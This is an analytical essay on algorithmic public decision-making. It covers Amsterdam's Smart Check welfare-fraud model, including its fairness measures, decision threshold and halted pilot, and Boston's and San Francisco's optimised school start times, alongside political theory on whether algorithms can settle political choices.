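Smart Check's model calculated a score from 15 facts about each applicant, called features. They included the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file, and whether the applicant had claimed benefits before. The designers left out gender, nationality and, after criticism, age. They also tried to avoid proxies, which are facts closely associated with a sensitive characteristic. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity in a city where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods.

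Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Few people would defend using comments on appearance, but other features are harder to judge. El Aazani and colleagues assessed each of 17 Rotterdam features. They accepted six, including age, missed appointments and type of household, and rejected eleven, including postcode, gender, number of children and "assertiveness". They rejected some features because they were unlawful or likely proxies, and others because they were subjective, changed too quickly or had little to do with whether a payment was correct.

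Reasonable people can disagree about whether to use age as a risk factor. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called it discriminatory. The committee allowed it, noting that cities already distinguish by age with good reason, for instance when they exempt people above pension age from these checks. Data on how well age predicts errors would not settle the disagreement, because neither side's argument depended on it.

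Nor can designers simply remove every proxy. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, compare the two cities and point out that every feature correlates to some extent with a protected characteristic. Assets do, and so does housing. Someone has to decide how much correlation is too much. (All three have roles at Algorithm Audit, so their support for the committee's method is not independent.)

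The type of model is a value choice too. Rotterdam tested a handful of algorithms and picked the one that performed best. That algorithm combined 500 decision trees, and El Aazani and colleagues thought it too complex to explain meaningfully to the people it selected. Amsterdam preferred an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate score for each feature and adds the scores up, so an official can see how much each feature contributed. Meuwese and colleagues consider this an improvement but doubt that it is enough for a resident who wants to contest the result, because how the model arrives at each score remains obscure. They also found no explanation of why the city had not considered simpler written rules.

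### How high a score must be

Before a score can be used, someone has to choose the threshold for acting on it. They can calculate that threshold exactly if they are willing to put a number on the harm done by each kind of mistake.

Let q be the probability that an application contains an error worth investigating. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, here a wrongful investigation, and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, an error that the city misses. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing extra. If the city flags the application, it will be wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP. If the city lets the application through, the expected cost is q × C_FN. Flagging is better when

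q × C_FN > (1 − q) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed error and a wrongful investigation are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, so the city should flag an application when an error is more likely than not. If a missed error is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The city would then investigate some people who have probably done nothing wrong. Near the threshold, this would be true of up to four out of five people investigated.

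This is inductive risk expressed in numbers. The hard part is agreeing on how much weight to give each kind of error, since they harm different people. A wrongful investigation mostly harms the applicant. A missed error costs taxpayers money, though it may also hurt an applicant who has to repay the money years later. A finance director and a benefit recipient could accept the same formula and probabilities but choose very different thresholds.

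Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If the scores are true probabilities, this threshold implies that the city considered a wrongful investigation about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error (0.56/0.44), which would fit its concern for applicants. But a model trained on cases more than half of which merited investigation will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that half of the training cases and 7 per cent of new applications deserve investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of about 1.27 to 1 in the training data. For new applicants, those odds must be multiplied by 7/93, which gives about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of roughly 9 per cent. Flagging people at 9 per cent makes sense only if a missed error is about ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation. This result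 is only an indication, because the 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share with real problems. Still, a threshold that looks as if it protects applicants may have done the opposite. Lighthouse Reports also concluded from the pilot results that the threshold was too low.

Rotterdam ranked everyone and investigated from the top, on average about 1,000 people a year, instead of choosing a threshold. The effective threshold was therefore the score of the last person investigated, just as the surveyors' threshold depends on how many damp flats they can inspect in a day.

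### Which mistakes to share out equally

Designers who want to know whether a model treats two groups alike must first choose what to compare. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures of fairness for the first version of Smart Check, and they do not all show bias in the same direction.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
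| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing worth investigating, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often wrong. It disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the other measures. The relative gap was widest in the false positive rate. Among applicants who should not have been flagged, the model flagged 44 per cent of those who were non-Dutch and 26 per cent of those who were Dutch.

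Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials had considered what a needless investigation does to people, and wanted that burden to fall evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was mainly about the efficiency of the predictions. This choice is defensible, but so is the opposite one, since a person who has been flagged could reasonably want their flag to be as reliable as anyone else's.

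### Why a model cannot pass every test

Even a well-designed model generally cannot satisfy all the measures of fairness at once. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), as did Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, and both sides' figures were largely right.

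Chouldechova's argument rests on an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the problem. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the problem whom the model flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, so 1 − PPV is the false discovery rate in the table. FPR is the false positive rate.

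A model is applied to two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a PPV of 0.5 and a TPR of 0.6 in both. In the group with a base rate of 10 per cent, 100 people have made an error and the model flags 60 of them. Half of all flags are wrong, so it also flags 60 of the 900 people who made no error, a false positive rate of about 6.7 per cent. In the group with a base rate of 20 per cent, the model flags 120 of the 200 people who made an error and 120 of the 800 who did not, a false positive rate of 15 per cent. Someone who made no error is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the model is equally good at finding errors.

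The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because every term on the right is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if the model never flags anyone wrongly, because PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions for scores that have not yet been converted to yes or no.

A city can also give up one kind of equality to get another. If it lowered the second group's false positive rate to 6.7 per cent while keeping flags equally reliable, it would find only about 53 of that group's 200 errors. That is 27 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the first group. Amsterdam's chosen measure would also leave the groups unequal. If the model wrongly flagged 6 per cent of everyone in each group, the risk for people without errors would be 6.7 per cent in the first and 7.5 per cent in the second.

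Under the theorem, groups with different base rates cannot be equal on every measure of bias at once. A change to the model can still narrow several gaps together, and improving its accuracy may do this. Lighthouse Reports therefore somewhat overstate the result when they write that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

The figures for the first Smart Check model imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch cases and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases were labelled as worth investigating. Part of this gap in base rates may be real, and part may reflect how officials had judged the two groups. The arithmetic is the same either way, but a city has a much stronger reason to correct for the difference if it believes its labels are biased than if it believes they are accurate.

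### Correcting the first model

The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

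Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers in the same way. They were also biased, but in the other direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, officials would have known that the model was unfair but might have assumed that the existing process was fair.

The data scientists then corrected the training data by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contained 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 Western applicants as 0.83, the two halves of the Western group balance. The opposite weights balance the non-Western group. The model can then no longer learn from these data that a non-Western nationality goes with a higher chance of error. (The numbers are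 invented, but the city's weights ran in these directions.)

The correction worked as the city intended. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests showed a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and the bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The correction also made things worse for full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the city had not checked for parenthood at all. Even the choice of which groups to include in a fairness test affects those left out.

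De Zwart thought this problem had no end. A model that is fair to migrants and to women may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. There is a practical limit to testing for this. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, so a pilot with 1,600 applicants would average fewer than two people per combination.

### The Participation Council's objection

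The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, which advised the city on work and income, did not. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 it advised them to stop the project.

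Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives three reasons for that advice. The council objected to features such as year of birth as discriminatory, thought the city was processing a great deal of personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and worried about the lack of transparency and democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 per cent and called the algorithm disproportionate.

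The city acted on the first objection by removing age and other features and taking more care to show that it was handling personal data responsibly. But the council had not asked for a better model. Proportionality is a judgement about whether the goal justifies the intrusion, and a lower error rate would have settled that question only in part. Officials could point out that caseworkers already screened every application and that Smart Check was meant to reduce the number of investigations. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed that the council would never have agreed and that there was too much emotion in the group. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said its members had distrusted the plan from the start.

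The elected city council played a smaller part at this stage than one might expect. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, learned of the project in March 2023, when officials had planned to start the pilot. She felt that the council was being informed rather than asked.

In January 2024, not long after the model ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council following an evaluation that found the body was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. A year later, the city created a successor under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The municipal executive must explicitly weigh the new body's advice if it arrives on time, but may reject it.

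### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications over several months in spring and summer, though sources differ on the exact dates. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, when the model flagged an application, an enforcement employee first checked whether it was worth investigating, a colleague then investigated it, and a third employee made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

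Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged more people than the old process had, although it was meant to flag fewer. Its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to lead to a real problem. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, which was the pattern the city had found in its own staff.

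The city's account is more favourable to the model. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the final evaluation found better performance and fewer false positives than with the old method, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports writes in its methodology that the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse is right, any verdict on performance rests on comparing one set of applicants with an earlier set, so neither account's verdict is very secure.

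Chance may also explain part of the bias. Suppose 800 women and 800 men had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 82 of the women and 67 of the men, a gap of 22 per cent. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may have been more conclusive. But to be sure a model does not discriminate, a city will usually need far more than 1,600 cases, and it can only collect them by continuing to use the model on people.

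Amsterdam was not willing to do that. De Koning conceded that the city could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating, and the team asked for about another 12 months to work on it. In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

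### Two readings of the failure

To de Koning and others who worked on it, Smart Check was an honest experiment that served its purpose. The city set out its criteria in advance, tested the model against them, published what it was doing and stopped when the results were poor. De Koning said the aim had been to see whether the idea would work, not to make it work no matter what. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for about four years, although the city's own evaluation found it only 50 per cent better at predicting fraud than random selection. The code included a script to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city never used it. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after other internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

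The critics thought that Amsterdam had tested the wrong thing. De Zwart accepted that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but still considered the project "fundamentally a bad idea". IJmker worried that all the protocols had obscured questions the council had never debated, such as what kinds of profiling are justified and what counts as bias. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts makes a similar point about fairness tests in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor about a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts explains that such tests can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether there is a good reason for it.

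The critics are right that no result of the pilot could have settled whether the city should profile applicants at all. Even if the model had flagged fewer people and shown no measurable bias, the city would still have had to answer the Participation Council's complaint about proportionality. One of de Zwart's arguments, which questions whether a city may use past behaviour to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict, is weaker than it looks. Smart Check estimated whether an application already submitted contained an error, which an investigator can check. The more serious worry is that it based this estimate on what other people had done.

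The critics' objections to the model also apply to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant choosing to return to a process with its own biases. Van der Vliet did not dispute this and said that the Participation Council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. Nobody had adjusted the caseworkers' decisions to reduce bias or set them a target for false positives. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

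## What makes a public decision political, and can an algorithm settle it?

A political decision, as this section uses the term, is a binding collective choice on which people reasonably disagree about the goals and about who should gain or lose. Amsterdam's Participation Council and the officials behind Smart Check, for example, disagreed about whether the goal justified the intrusion. People usually mean this kind of disagreement when they call a decision political. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Political Decision-Making* (Vera Hoyos and Cárdenas Marín, 2025) counts a decision as political if it meets any one of four criteria: it distributes power or resources beyond the personal sphere, comes out of an official institution, involves conflicting interests, or has a collective impact. That definition would cover almost everything a government does, including issuing a parking permit,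 so the narrower one is more useful here.

### Disagreement, conciliation and conflict

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron described what he called the circumstances of politics. Latham-Gambi, in *The Circumstances of Politics*, quotes the two conditions: citizens feel a need for "a common framework or decision or course of action", and they disagree about what it should be. Both conditions are necessary. Neighbours can disagree for years about the best time to get up, and nobody has to settle the matter. But if one bus serves three schools, the district has to set the hours for all of them, and a family that wanted a different hour must live with the result. Latham-Gambi warns against looking only at the disagreement, because people's willingness to keep acting together is fragile and needs support.

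Bernard Crick, a British political theorist, put more weight on how politics handles such differences. In *In Defence of Politics* (1962), he described it as a way of ruling divided communities by conciliating their interests, giving each group a share of power that reflects its importance to the whole. One chapter defends politics against the belief that every public problem is a technical one. On Crick's account, even a computed plan that suited everybody would be lacking, because nobody had a share in making it.

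The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe believes conciliation never fully succeeds. *On the Political* (2005) argues that conflict is permanent, that every settlement excludes some alternative, and that democracy at its best turns enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their side. Mouffe therefore distrusts attempts to present a political question as one for experts, because the losers still disagree but no longer have a respectable way to say so.

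A fourth account came from town planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) distinguished the "tame" problems of science and engineering from the "wicked" problems of social policy. Chess is tame because its rules define winning. Traffic congestion is wicked. One planner may see too few roads, another too many cars and a third too many houses far from work, and each description implies its own solution. Wicked problems also have no definite end, and planners cannot practise on them, because a motorway built as a trial is hard to remove. Rittel and Webber concluded that talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense without severe qualifications. Wikipedia's *Wicked problem* traces the term's modern sense to a 1967 editorial in which C. West Churchman argued that operations researchers, whose discipline designs optimisers, have a moral duty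 to tell managers which parts of a problem their solutions have failed to tame.

The four accounts differ on whether politics can end a conflict or only contain it, but in all four, better information alone would not remove the conflict. This is the main difficulty for an algorithm.

### No correct answers to learn from

In 2018 a candidate for mayor of Tama, near Tokyo, campaigned on a promise to let AI run the city. Supporters argued that a machine would lack a politician's stubbornness and personal failings. In *Between Technochauvinism and Human-Centrism* (2022), the political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger reject such proposals for the top layer of politics, where a community sets its goals.

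Builders train and test a predictive model against ground truth, meaning known correct answers, such as a bank's records of who repaid a loan. There is no such answer to whether a town was right to build a swimming pool instead of running more buses, because residents judge the result by different standards and what benefits some of them leaves others worse off.

This argument allows that political questions may have right answers. The political theorist Charles Beitz held that equal respect depends on how people are treated as well as on how a decision was reached. A majority that closes every school in a minority neighbourhood treats its residents badly even if it counted their votes. According to Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2012), Waldron replied that such a standard is "unusable in society's name" as long as people disagree about which outcomes are respectful. Waldron's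 objection is too strong as a general rule, since courts enforce contested rights against majorities, and König and Wenzelburger accept that they should. But it applies well to training data. There may be a correct answer about the swimming pool, but a city that wanted to label its past decisions as right or wrong would first have to choose whose labels to use.

A city could train a model on earlier councils' decisions, and the model might predict the next vote. But voters sometimes elect a new council precisely because they want something else. The lack of ground truth, or correct answers to learn from, is a direct objection to predictive models that claim to make political choices. An optimiser needs only an objective and some facts, such as distances and the price of a bus, so for optimisers the lack of ground truth leads to the question of where the objective comes from.

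König and Wenzelburger also argue that outcomes are only loosely connected with earlier decisions. Robberies may fall for reasons unrelated to a new policy, and even if the policy worked, voters may not notice or may judge it by party loyalty. A system that tried to maximise public satisfaction would therefore be following a poor signal. The argument is weaker in a municipality, where a parent knows exactly which body changed the school hours. It also applies to elected politicians, who get credit and blame for things they did not cause, so it gives no reason to prefer people to machines.

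They add that political situations are rarely alike and that opinions shift, so a model has little regularity to learn from. For example, Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* recalls that in 2011 two economists recommended starting high school later in the day, as a reform less likely to be "politically controversial". Six years later, the same reform caused one of the worst crises of a Boston mayor's time in office. A predictive model would probably have missed this too. This argument is also weaker against an optimiser, which officials can run again when priorities change, and many local decisions do recur, such as adopting the annual budget.

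An optimisation algorithm starts from a given goal, whereas democratic politics is partly a way of working out what the goals should be. People hear each other's reasons, come to see an issue differently, and can reverse the decision later. König and Wenzelburger conclude that algorithms have no place in setting goals, but would allow them in lower-level decisions where objectives are clear and stable and similar situations recur, as when Danish municipalities predict how many older residents in an area will need help.

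This is a somewhat flattering description of local democracy. Many votes follow party lines, with nobody changing their mind, and higher levels of government set many local goals. For example, California's legislature, not San Francisco's school district, decided that the city's high schools should start no earlier than 8:30. Still, somebody has to set the goals, and people often learn what they want in the process. Algorithms need not be excluded from that process. A tool that shows residents what they would have to give up to reach a goal could help them decide whether they still want it.

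### What an optimiser can contribute

Some local goals are widely shared. Few people want missed bin collections or empty buses. If one plan does better than another on one agreed goal and no worse on the rest, there is little to argue about. Economists say the first plan dominates the second. An optimiser can discard dominated plans without anyone deciding how much each goal matters. Choosing between the remaining plans means giving up something on one goal to gain on another.

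An optimiser can also put a price on the choice between those remaining plans. Suppose schedule A saves a school district $15 million a year but moves 60 schools by more than an hour, while schedule B saves $5 million and moves 20. (The numbers are invented.) Let k be what it is worth, in millions of dollars a year, to spare one school such a move. A is better if

15 − 60k > 5 − 20k,

which means k < 0.25. The district should choose A only if sparing a school is worth less than $250,000 a year. No data set contains k. But a committee can discuss that figure more usefully than it can discuss whether money matters more than families.

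The economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller argue in *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* (2020) that a machine-learning system needs an explicit objective, while policy often rests on aims that politicians have left vague. Writing the objective down can expose a conflict that the vague wording hid, which helps residents who want to hold somebody to account. But vagueness also helps people with different aims to agree. Councillors may all vote for a park "for everyone" and discover later that they disagree about allowing dogs. If they had to settle that question first, they might not agree to build the park.

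Vera Hoyos and Cárdenas Marín summarise a bolder reply from McEvoy, who argues that governments would have a moral obligation to consult AI systems if engineers could make them ethically robust, since human judgement is full of biases that are hard to detect. The obligation is only to consult, so this is a case for decision support. The argument also depends on people being able to recognise an ethically robust system, but people who disagree about a political question would disagree, for the same reasons, about whether a system was ethically robust.

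These replies suggest that elected people choose the ends and algorithms help to find the means, which is close to what König and Wenzelburger propose. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that public officials do not separate ends from means in this way. They cannot rank their values in advance, because how much of one they would give up for another depends on the options in front of them. They choose between policies that combine the values in different proportions, and find out what they prefer by choosing. Means also have effects of their own. For example, a bus timetable is a means of getting children to school, but it also affects when a five-year-old gets up and whether a parent can keep a job. König and Wenzelburger concede part of this when they note that, even with an agreed objective, someone has to decide exactly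 what to optimise and how to measure it.

### Boston's school hours

In 2017 Boston tried to change the hours of most of its public schools using an optimiser. According to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), the district's 125 schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve several of them. About 73 per cent of secondary students started at or before 8:00, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. Most parents and staff in a district survey wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but starting every school then would have required far more buses.

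Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won a competition that the district held to improve its buses. They describe their method in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019), in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Their first algorithm designs bus routes. The second chooses a start time for each school, using estimates of bus costs from the first. In simplified form, it looks for the set of times that minimises

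Σ c(s, tₛ) + Σ d(s, tₛ, r, tᵣ).

Here tₛ is the start time of school s. The first sum runs over single schools and can include, for example, a penalty for starting a high school at 7:30. The second runs over pairs of schools, s and r, because whether a bus can serve one and then the other depends on both start times. Those pairs make the problem hard. Three possible times for each of 120 schools give 3¹²⁰ schedules, about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷, which matches the figure the district quoted at the time. That is too many to check, so the program improves a schedule bit by bit. People had to choose the penalties, and different penalties produce different schedules.

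Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that those people wanted later hours for teenagers, earlier dismissal for young children, priority for special education programmes, a fairer distribution of start times and no budget increase. The result was impressive by these standards. *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will* (Sparks, 2019) puts the projected savings at $20 million a year. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, gives figures on race in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), and the public broadcaster WGBH (2017) reported others from the school committee's meeting.

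| Group and outcome | Existing hours | Approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8:00 | 27% | 94% |
| Elementary pupils dismissed after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Students of all ages starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% of white students | about 54% of every major racial group |
| Elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% of white, 27% of Latino and 31% of Black pupils | just under half of every group |

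The last two rows both concern racial equality but give very different impressions. Across all ages, the plan gave more students a start time that families liked and spread those times evenly across racial groups. Among elementary pupils, it achieved equality by starting many more children in every group before 8:00, because teenagers had taken much of the popular middle slot.

### Who gained, who lost and who protested

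The mayor-appointed school committee approved the plan unanimously on 6 December 2017, and families saw each school's new time the following evening. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. Mendell Elementary School would let pupils out at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and one father there calculated that a five-year-old would spend 11 hours at school on some days. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside others, would start at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. One Henderson pupil, a three-year-old fed overnight through a tube, needed almost two hours to get ready.

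Other families were pleased, including many with teenagers and at least one with three children at the Henderson. But support was uncertain even among those the change was meant to help. Citizens for Public Schools' *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee* mentions a youth programme that asked three dozen students and found all of them opposed. A later dismissal could stop them from collecting younger siblings or getting to a job. Three dozen students from one programme don't represent the city, but the statement says that officials had not asked the students themselves.

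Within days, more than 8,000 people had signed a petition and about 80 had testified against the plan. Parents held signs that read "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors wrote to ask for a delay, and Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council and later mayor, threatened to vote against the school budget. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new hours. In a letter quoted in Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*, he maintained that the schedules achieved their academic goal but had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He resigned the next year.

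The district kept the new bus routes, which had already taken about 50 buses off the road and saved up to $5 million a year. The MIT team reported that service to students had not suffered. The same researchers had worked on both the routes and the new hours, using closely related methods. But the new routes were better than the old ones in some respects and worse in almost none, while the new hours made some families better off and others worse off.

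### Was it the algorithm, the objectives or the process?

Some of the first people to defend the algorithm opposed the schedule. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts argued in the Boston Globe that the algorithm had only done what school officials asked, and that the fault lay with the political process that set its priorities. Ito changed his position after meeting the MIT team, who showed a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, compared with about 15 per cent of families in the school system. He came to think the plan was better for most people, and that families would have agreed if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising for. The news site K-12 Dive quotes a similar explanation from Bertsimas, that when a change hurts your own children, "it is hard to see the big picture".

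That explanation fits some of the protesters but not the civil rights groups. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations supported later hours for high schools but objected to what the district's equity analysis measured. They argued that an equal share of disruption is harder on parents of colour, who more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours and cannot pay for care after a school day that ends at 1:15. By their count, the plan would put more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80 per cent of Asian ones, in the unpopular slots before 8:00 or after 9:00. Both sides wanted racial equity, and the optimiser could have worked with either definition of it.

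The dispute was also factual. John Hanlon, the district's chief of operations, said that research favoured 7:15 or 7:30 over 9:30 for young children, according to CBS News' *Boston Parents Voice Concerns Over New School Start Times*. Chang and committee members acknowledged at the same meeting that there was little research on such early starts. Evidence could in principle settle this, and a plan that moved so many young children to 7:15 needed more of it.

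Goodman blames the process. The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but it had not made clear how much individual schools' hours might change or let families try out the model. It had mostly asked people which hours they preferred without explaining the trade-offs. Roy Karp, the father of the three-year-old at the Henderson, told WBUR that the district tended to announce a policy and then do damage control. Goodman also considers that too many families may have found the change unacceptable, however well anyone explained it.

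The most specific fault was in the objectives. Wu demanded that no school move by more than an hour from one year to the next, and Ito notes that the team could have added constraints to rule out extreme cases. With such a limit, Mendell's pupils would not have lost more than two hours from the end of their day. But The Regulatory Review points out that more stability would have meant less equity, because the families with the best hours would have kept more of them. Martin accepted the limits of the team's work, telling Sparks, "The algorithm is not able to make a political decision." The decision about how much equity to give up belonged to the committee, which had voted for the aims a day before the public saw what they meant for each school.

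The algorithm did make the trade-off between age groups clear, much as Coyle and Weller would expect. According to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018), few parents had previously realised that later hours for teenagers would mean earlier ones for small children. Stephen Goldsmith, the former mayor of Indianapolis whose work on discretion came up earlier, thought the project worthwhile because it was better to know about the disparities than not to.

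### A second attempt in San Francisco

Three years later, Delarue and Martin worked with Zhen Lian on the same problem in San Francisco. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma in which policymakers understand the objectives but cannot solve the optimisation problem, while researchers can solve it but do not know the policy well enough to define it. The team therefore gave up some precision. According to UVA Darden, Delarue's business school, they used a simpler estimate of bus costs that produced a schedule in tens of seconds instead of Boston's 30 minutes. They narrowed the possible schedules to a few thousand good ones and built a spreadsheet in which officials could tick constraints and see which schedules remained. The researchers report that the officials' competing objectives were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized" at the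 start.

The San Francisco district adopted new hours for its 133 schools in 2021, saving about $5.5 million a year, and a later survey suggested that most of the elementary school parents and staff who responded approved. This supports Lindblom's view that people work out their ends while comparing means. It is weaker evidence that an interactive tool would have saved the Boston plan. A new state law obliged San Francisco to act, its schools were teaching online when the district planned the change, and some of its families were used to a confusing system with up to 18 different start times. The tool was also a spreadsheet used mainly by officials, so it would not have addressed Boston parents' complaint that they had been left out.

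Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, have since tested how well people can state their goals to an optimiser, using language models to play principals, parents and administrators. Each simulated person had fixed preferences and had to choose hours for ten schools from 59,049 possible schedules. The system found their best schedule 17 per cent of the time when they tried to explain everything in one message, and 65 per cent of the time after a conversation in which they could react to proposals. So even people with fixed preferences may need to see options before the optimiser can be given the right objective. But each conversation served only one person. If a parent and a transport manager came away with different ideal schedules, the district would still have to choose between them, because it has only one set of buses.

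### Potholes, school places and a library

Public decisions are political to different degrees, and the degree can change. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe, in *Problematizing "Wickedness"* (2019), criticise Rittel and Webber for dividing problems into two kinds when the differences are gradual. König and Wenzelburger's two conditions, agreed objectives and regular decisions, give a rough way to judge how political a decision is.

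Pothole repair is a mostly technical decision. Almost everyone wants smooth roads, a council makes thousands of similar decisions a year, and a crew can come back if it chose the wrong hole. Many English councils already act on a pothole once it reaches a fixed depth, often 40 millimetres. Ranking the repairs still involves some choices about who benefits. A program that ranks holes by traffic sends crews to main roads first, and one that relies on residents' reports favours streets where people report more. Boston had this problem with Street Bump, an app that detected bumps through drivers' phones and so collected less information in areas where fewer people had smartphones. A council can correct for that without a public debate about the purpose of roads. With the same software, the ranking becomes more political if the repair budget covers only half the town.

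Assigning school places is also a regular task, but people agree much less about what it should achieve. Districts assign thousands of children every year, and an algorithm can apply the rules faster and more consistently than a clerk. However, parents want a good school nearby, and a city may also want its schools to be racially and socially mixed. Boston's assignment algorithm shortened journeys but reduced integration, according to Boston magazine's *An Algorithm “Diminished Integration” at Boston Schools, a Report Found*. The report it describes found that no assignment system could give every child a good school close to home when the good schools were unevenly spread. San Francisco's school board voted to replace its assignment algorithm after it frustrated families and failed to promote equity. Sometimes a district can do better on both goals. Sparks (2023), in *Researchers Used AI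 to Rezone School Districts. Here’s What They Found*, describes a study in which redrawn catchment areas made schools more integrated without lengthening bus rides. Families who chose a house for its catchment area could still lose out, and attempts at rezoning often provoke a backlash.

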